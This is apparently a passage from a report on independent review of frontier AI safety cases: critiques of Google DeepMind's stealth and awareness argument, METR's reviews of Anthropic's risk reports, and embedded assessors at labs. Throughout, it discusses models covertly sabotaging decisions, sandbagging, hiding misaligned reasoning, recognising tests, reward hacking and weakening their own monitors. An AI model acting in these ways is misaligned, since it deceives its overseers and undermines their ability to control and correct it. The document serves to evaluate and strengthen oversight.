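The team found many of the problems on the first reading, once they combined their notes. How much each person spotted depended on their experience with AI, testing and safety engineering. A developer that can't wait three months for a full review could therefore learn a lot from a week of independent reading by a few people with different backgrounds. The full review is still worth doing, because it gives reviewers time to develop their doubts into arguments that the developer has to answer.

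### What the reviewers found

Google DeepMind had already raised half of the twenty defeaters on the list. Several of the new ones are objections to the claim that a model needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness to do severe harm. A model with no awareness of its situation could still do harm if its instructions contained the relevant facts. A model without stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight, or act openly if staff agreed with what it was doing.

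The reviewers therefore want the developer to show that the model lacks both abilities, not just one. Google DeepMind could easily have done this at the time, since Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on both sets of tests. With this requirement, the argument would no longer have held once either set of results stopped supporting it.

#### The counter-examples

Google DeepMind assumes in its argument that people under ordinary oversight can't do severe harm. The reviewers dispute this by citing the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 and Knight Capital's trading losses of 2012. In both cases, a single faulty change got past ordinary controls without anyone needing to hide anything. Only the CrowdStrike outage clearly meets the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, but one counter-example is enough to refute the assumption as written.

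Google DeepMind could reply that these were accidents, while its argument is about sabotage. That reply is partly right, because a saboteur has to find a harmful change that will pass review, whereas an accident only has to happen once among millions of changes. But a model that submits thousands of changes also gets many attempts, and a deliberate fault can look exactly like an accidental one.

A better counter-example appears only in passing in the review's appendix. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion after a junior trader hid enormous bets behind fictitious trades. The trader acted deliberately and covertly under ordinary oversight. Staff had failed to follow up dozens of alerts, so it is hard to argue that the trader needed exceptional stealth.

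The reviewers also read the sources behind the argument. Google DeepMind cites a 2024 paper by Ngo and colleagues to support the claim that a misaligned model needs situational awareness to do severe harm. The same paper discusses failures that don't need it, such as reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The reviewers also found that the reference labelled "threat modelling and examples" led only to a short paragraph comparing AIs with employees. Checking references like this takes a few hours and needs no access to the company.

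#### How far the test results go

The reviewers rated the evidence on a five-step scale from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation":

| Claim | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect what real scheming would take | Moderately |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than humans on them | Moderately |
| It lacks top human-level stealth | Weakly |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic awareness | Weakly |
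| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails them | Moderately |
| It lacks sufficient awareness | Weakly |

The results are reasonable evidence of what the model did in the tests, but weak evidence of what it could do in a real deployment. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a model that can't find and change its own settings fails the awareness tests 95 percent of the time, and a model that can do so fails 30 percent of the time. On Bloomfield and Rushby's measure, which runs from −1 to 1, a failure then scores about 0.52 as evidence that the model lacks this skill. If a model could also become aware of its situation through its memory or its instructions, which the tests don't cover, models that are aware in this broader sense might fail 70 percent of the time. The same failure would then score only about 0.15 as evidence that the model lacks awareness.

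Barrett and colleagues didn't publish such numbers, because the probabilities would have been too subjective and the tests overlap. The two people who weighed the evidence found that doing so made them look at it from several angles, but that the ratings weren't directly useful. A team short of time could skip the ratings and ask what else might explain each result.

#### The three counter-cases

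In the first counter-case, the reviewers argue that the test results can't support the conclusion. They give six reasons, any one of which would be enough if it were strong. One is that the tests measure what a model does, so they can't distinguish a model that doesn't understand its situation from one that understands it and chooses not to act. The reviewers also object that Google DeepMind doesn't prove the model wasn't sandbagging. Nobody knows how to prove this, so a fairer complaint is that the company didn't report trying to draw out hidden ability, for example by looking inside the model.

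The second counter-case is about human oversight. The paper doesn't specify who reviews the AI's work, who can stop it or how quickly. In Google DeepMind's own Decision Sabotage results, models swayed people's decisions undetected in 35 to 56 percent of attempts, which counts against the assumption that oversight works. Oversight may also weaken over time if AIs help to write the monitors and logs later used to oversee them. This seems the most damaging of the three counter-cases, because how much stealth an AI needs depends on how good the oversight is.

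In the third, the reviewers argue that test results aren't enough for a high-stakes deployment without evidence about the company itself, including whether its staff are competent and can report problems without fear of blame. Google DeepMind may well have such evidence, but it doesn't mention any in its case.

### Was the standard fair?

The reviewers also called the paper's tests thoughtful and the decision to release them commendable, and they found the paper unusually open about its structure, its dependence on tests and its weaknesses. They then judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, although it may have been only research.

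Some findings apply whether the case is a research paper or was used to deploy a model. Both need a top-level claim that matches the argument, defined terms, and sources that support what they are cited for. Other findings, such as a missing test plan with confidence levels or the lack of a signed acceptance of the remaining risk, are fair only if someone relied on the case to deploy a model.

Google DeepMind later relied on the argument in assessing Gemini 3 Pro, and its 2026 framework cites the paper as an example of a safety case. This strengthens the reviewers' position, because the strict standard, though somewhat unfair to the May 2025 paper, is appropriate for an argument used in this way.

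### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, the independent evaluator, had much more access when it reviewed Anthropic's reports. It read them without redactions, saw Anthropic's internal reviews and asked the company dozens of questions. METR gave each claim separate ratings for the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and its own agreement with the claim. It also graded each problem as minor, significant or critical, so a reader can tell which ones could change the conclusion. The Google DeepMind review lists defeaters without grading their severity.

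The first review covered the pilot report on Claude Opus 4. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers part of the company-wide report of February 2026.

| Report | METR's view of the conclusion | Main dispute | Redactions in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
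| Pilot, Claude Opus 4 | Agrees that sabotage risk is very low | The model might hide simple misaligned reasoning, or recognise tests without showing it | Justified on balance |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agrees that the risk is very low but not negligible | Weak evidence about the model's alignment and the limits of its abilities | Five, all reasonable, though part of one could be public |
| Automated research, February 2026 | Agrees that the risk is very low | The report's evidence is inadequate | None for METR to judge |

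#### What access revealed

For the pilot, METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One was that the company hadn't penalised the model for writing misaligned thoughts in its reasoning, since such penalties could teach a model to hide them. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. Readers of the published text could not have discovered that this answer might be wrong, but when METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised the report.

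METR also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, so it could check those answers against what the employees believed. By the time of publication it had interviewed only one, who didn't substantially contradict the company. One interview is a very weak check, but the method is good, and other reviewers should use it with more people.

A second discovery concerned the staff survey that was Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't soon replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants thought it could do so within three months. But five had first answered that this was likely or already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers. METR later learned that one of them had never given a direct negative answer, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

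A bigger flaw was that the lowest probability survey participants could choose was "<50% chance", so someone who thought the chance was 40 percent gave the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Sixteen such answers can't establish that a risk is very low. METR recommends adding an option such as "below 1 percent" or letting people enter any figure.

#### Agreeing with a conclusion but not its evidence

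METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in all three reviews, but this is less reassuring because its agreement sometimes depended on how the models had performed after release. METR would probably have disagreed about automated research if it had relied only on the evidence in the February report. It agreed because of its own tests, and because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. In the sabotage review, METR would also have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

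A safe record after release is evidence about risk, but it can't justify the decision to release, because it didn't exist when the decision was made. Anyone who cites an outside review to support a safety case should therefore state whether the reviewer accepted the argument or only the conclusion.

Anthropic revised the sabotage report after seeing METR's comments. In its review of the revised version, METR dropped two significant problems and six minor ones but kept both of its major objections. It now agreed, rather than mostly agreed, that Anthropic's training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals. METR advises people to read its review of the original version, which is sensible because the revised report no longer shows what Anthropic first thought sufficient.

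#### Who controlled the text

Anthropic could check each of METR's reviews for confidential information before publication, and it changed nothing in the review of the pilot. For the Opus 4.6 and February reports, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. It didn't use the veto, and the only change was that METR reworded one minor point about training. Even an unused veto matters, because the public may never hear about a review that a company blocks. Anthropic reduced this risk by letting METR disclose from the start that it was doing the reviews. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

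### When outsiders write the assessment

A reviewer who responds to a company's report mostly discusses the questions the company chose. METR has also begun writing its own assessments, including a *Frontier Risk Report* in May 2026. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites that report to support the claim that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model, for example on whether monitors cover every deployment.

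In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

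Five short redactions had little effect on METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report. In the November assessment, METR saw more evidence but could publish less of it, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A second reviewer with the same access would at least let readers see whether two teams interpreted the evidence the same way.

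#### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team of six METR staff was getting employee-like access. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside a bank. METR will publish its results, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report. This is a clear improvement on the terms of the earlier reviews. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

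A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Two of them have described their work:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine oversight, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
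- Transluce is spending six weeks on OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its staff will judge how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

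Access with a fixed scope works well for checking a claim the company has already made, but much less well for finding something the company overlooked. Anthropic's biological filters were off for eleven months on platforms that nobody at the company had considered a source of risk, so nobody would have included those platforms in an assessor's scope. An assessor who could talk to any employee and look at any system would have had a better chance of noticing the problem.

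Apollo Research has secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If it uses that right to list what it couldn't examine, readers won't mistake a narrow assessment for a finding that the system is safe. The assessors can also examine models during training, which matters because some dangers appear long before release. As Apollo Research points out, tests on a finished model couldn't have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

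### Do safety cases just produce paperwork?

Some safety engineers distrust even well-reviewed safety cases. Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, has long warned of confirmation bias, in which people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest.

The RAF Nimrod's safety case is the standard example of a flawed one. The people who produced it assumed the aircraft was already safe because the type had flown for more than thirty years, and they missed the danger that caused the 2006 crash. In his review of the accident, Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and more useful to the people operating the aircraft.

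Frontier developers have at least as much reason to fool themselves. They want to release their models, and few have had a catastrophe that would make them doubt their arguments. It is also tempting to treat the lack of serious incidents so far as evidence of safety, as METR's reviews show.

#### Reviewers who try to break the case

One way to counter this bias is to have someone else argue the opposite side. Barrett and colleagues followed Leveson's own advice and tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy. OpenAI's dissent reports for training runs apply the same idea inside the company.

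Outside review works only if the reviewers can affect the release decision. Google DeepMind's model had been public for about a year when the review appeared, too late to change its release. A hostile reviewer will always find something to object to, and a company that receives twenty objections of unknown importance may ignore them all. Reviewers should grade their objections by importance, as METR does, and the developer should publish an answer to each serious one.

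#### Testing whether decision-makers understand

Even a case that survives hostile review can fail if the person who signs it hasn't understood it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, the 2026 paper that reports the RobotCorp trial, proposes making decision-makers' understanding a stated part of the decision, so that others can assess it. The trial suggests that such understanding helps, since its participants twice narrowed the decision as they came to understand how weak the evidence was. But they had spent twelve weeks building the case themselves, which no chief executive will do.

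For a busy executive, the assessment could be a short interview with someone who didn't write the case. In the invented company, an interviewer might ask the head of engineering:

- What would make the risk from changes to shared settings ten times higher than the estimate? (The staged release might stop only half of the harmful changes that reviewers miss.)
- Which important claim has the least evidence behind it? (That only 1 in 10,000 of the agent's changes to shared settings is harmful, which would take nearly three years to test.)
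- When would you have to stop relying on the case, even if nothing had gone wrong? (After six months, or earlier if the agent makes more than 385 risky changes a week.)

Someone who can't answer the interviewer's questions has no basis for accepting the risk, however good the document is. The interview could become a formality if staff prepare the answers in advance, so the interviewer should write new questions each time and include at least one about a failure that the safety case doesn't mention.
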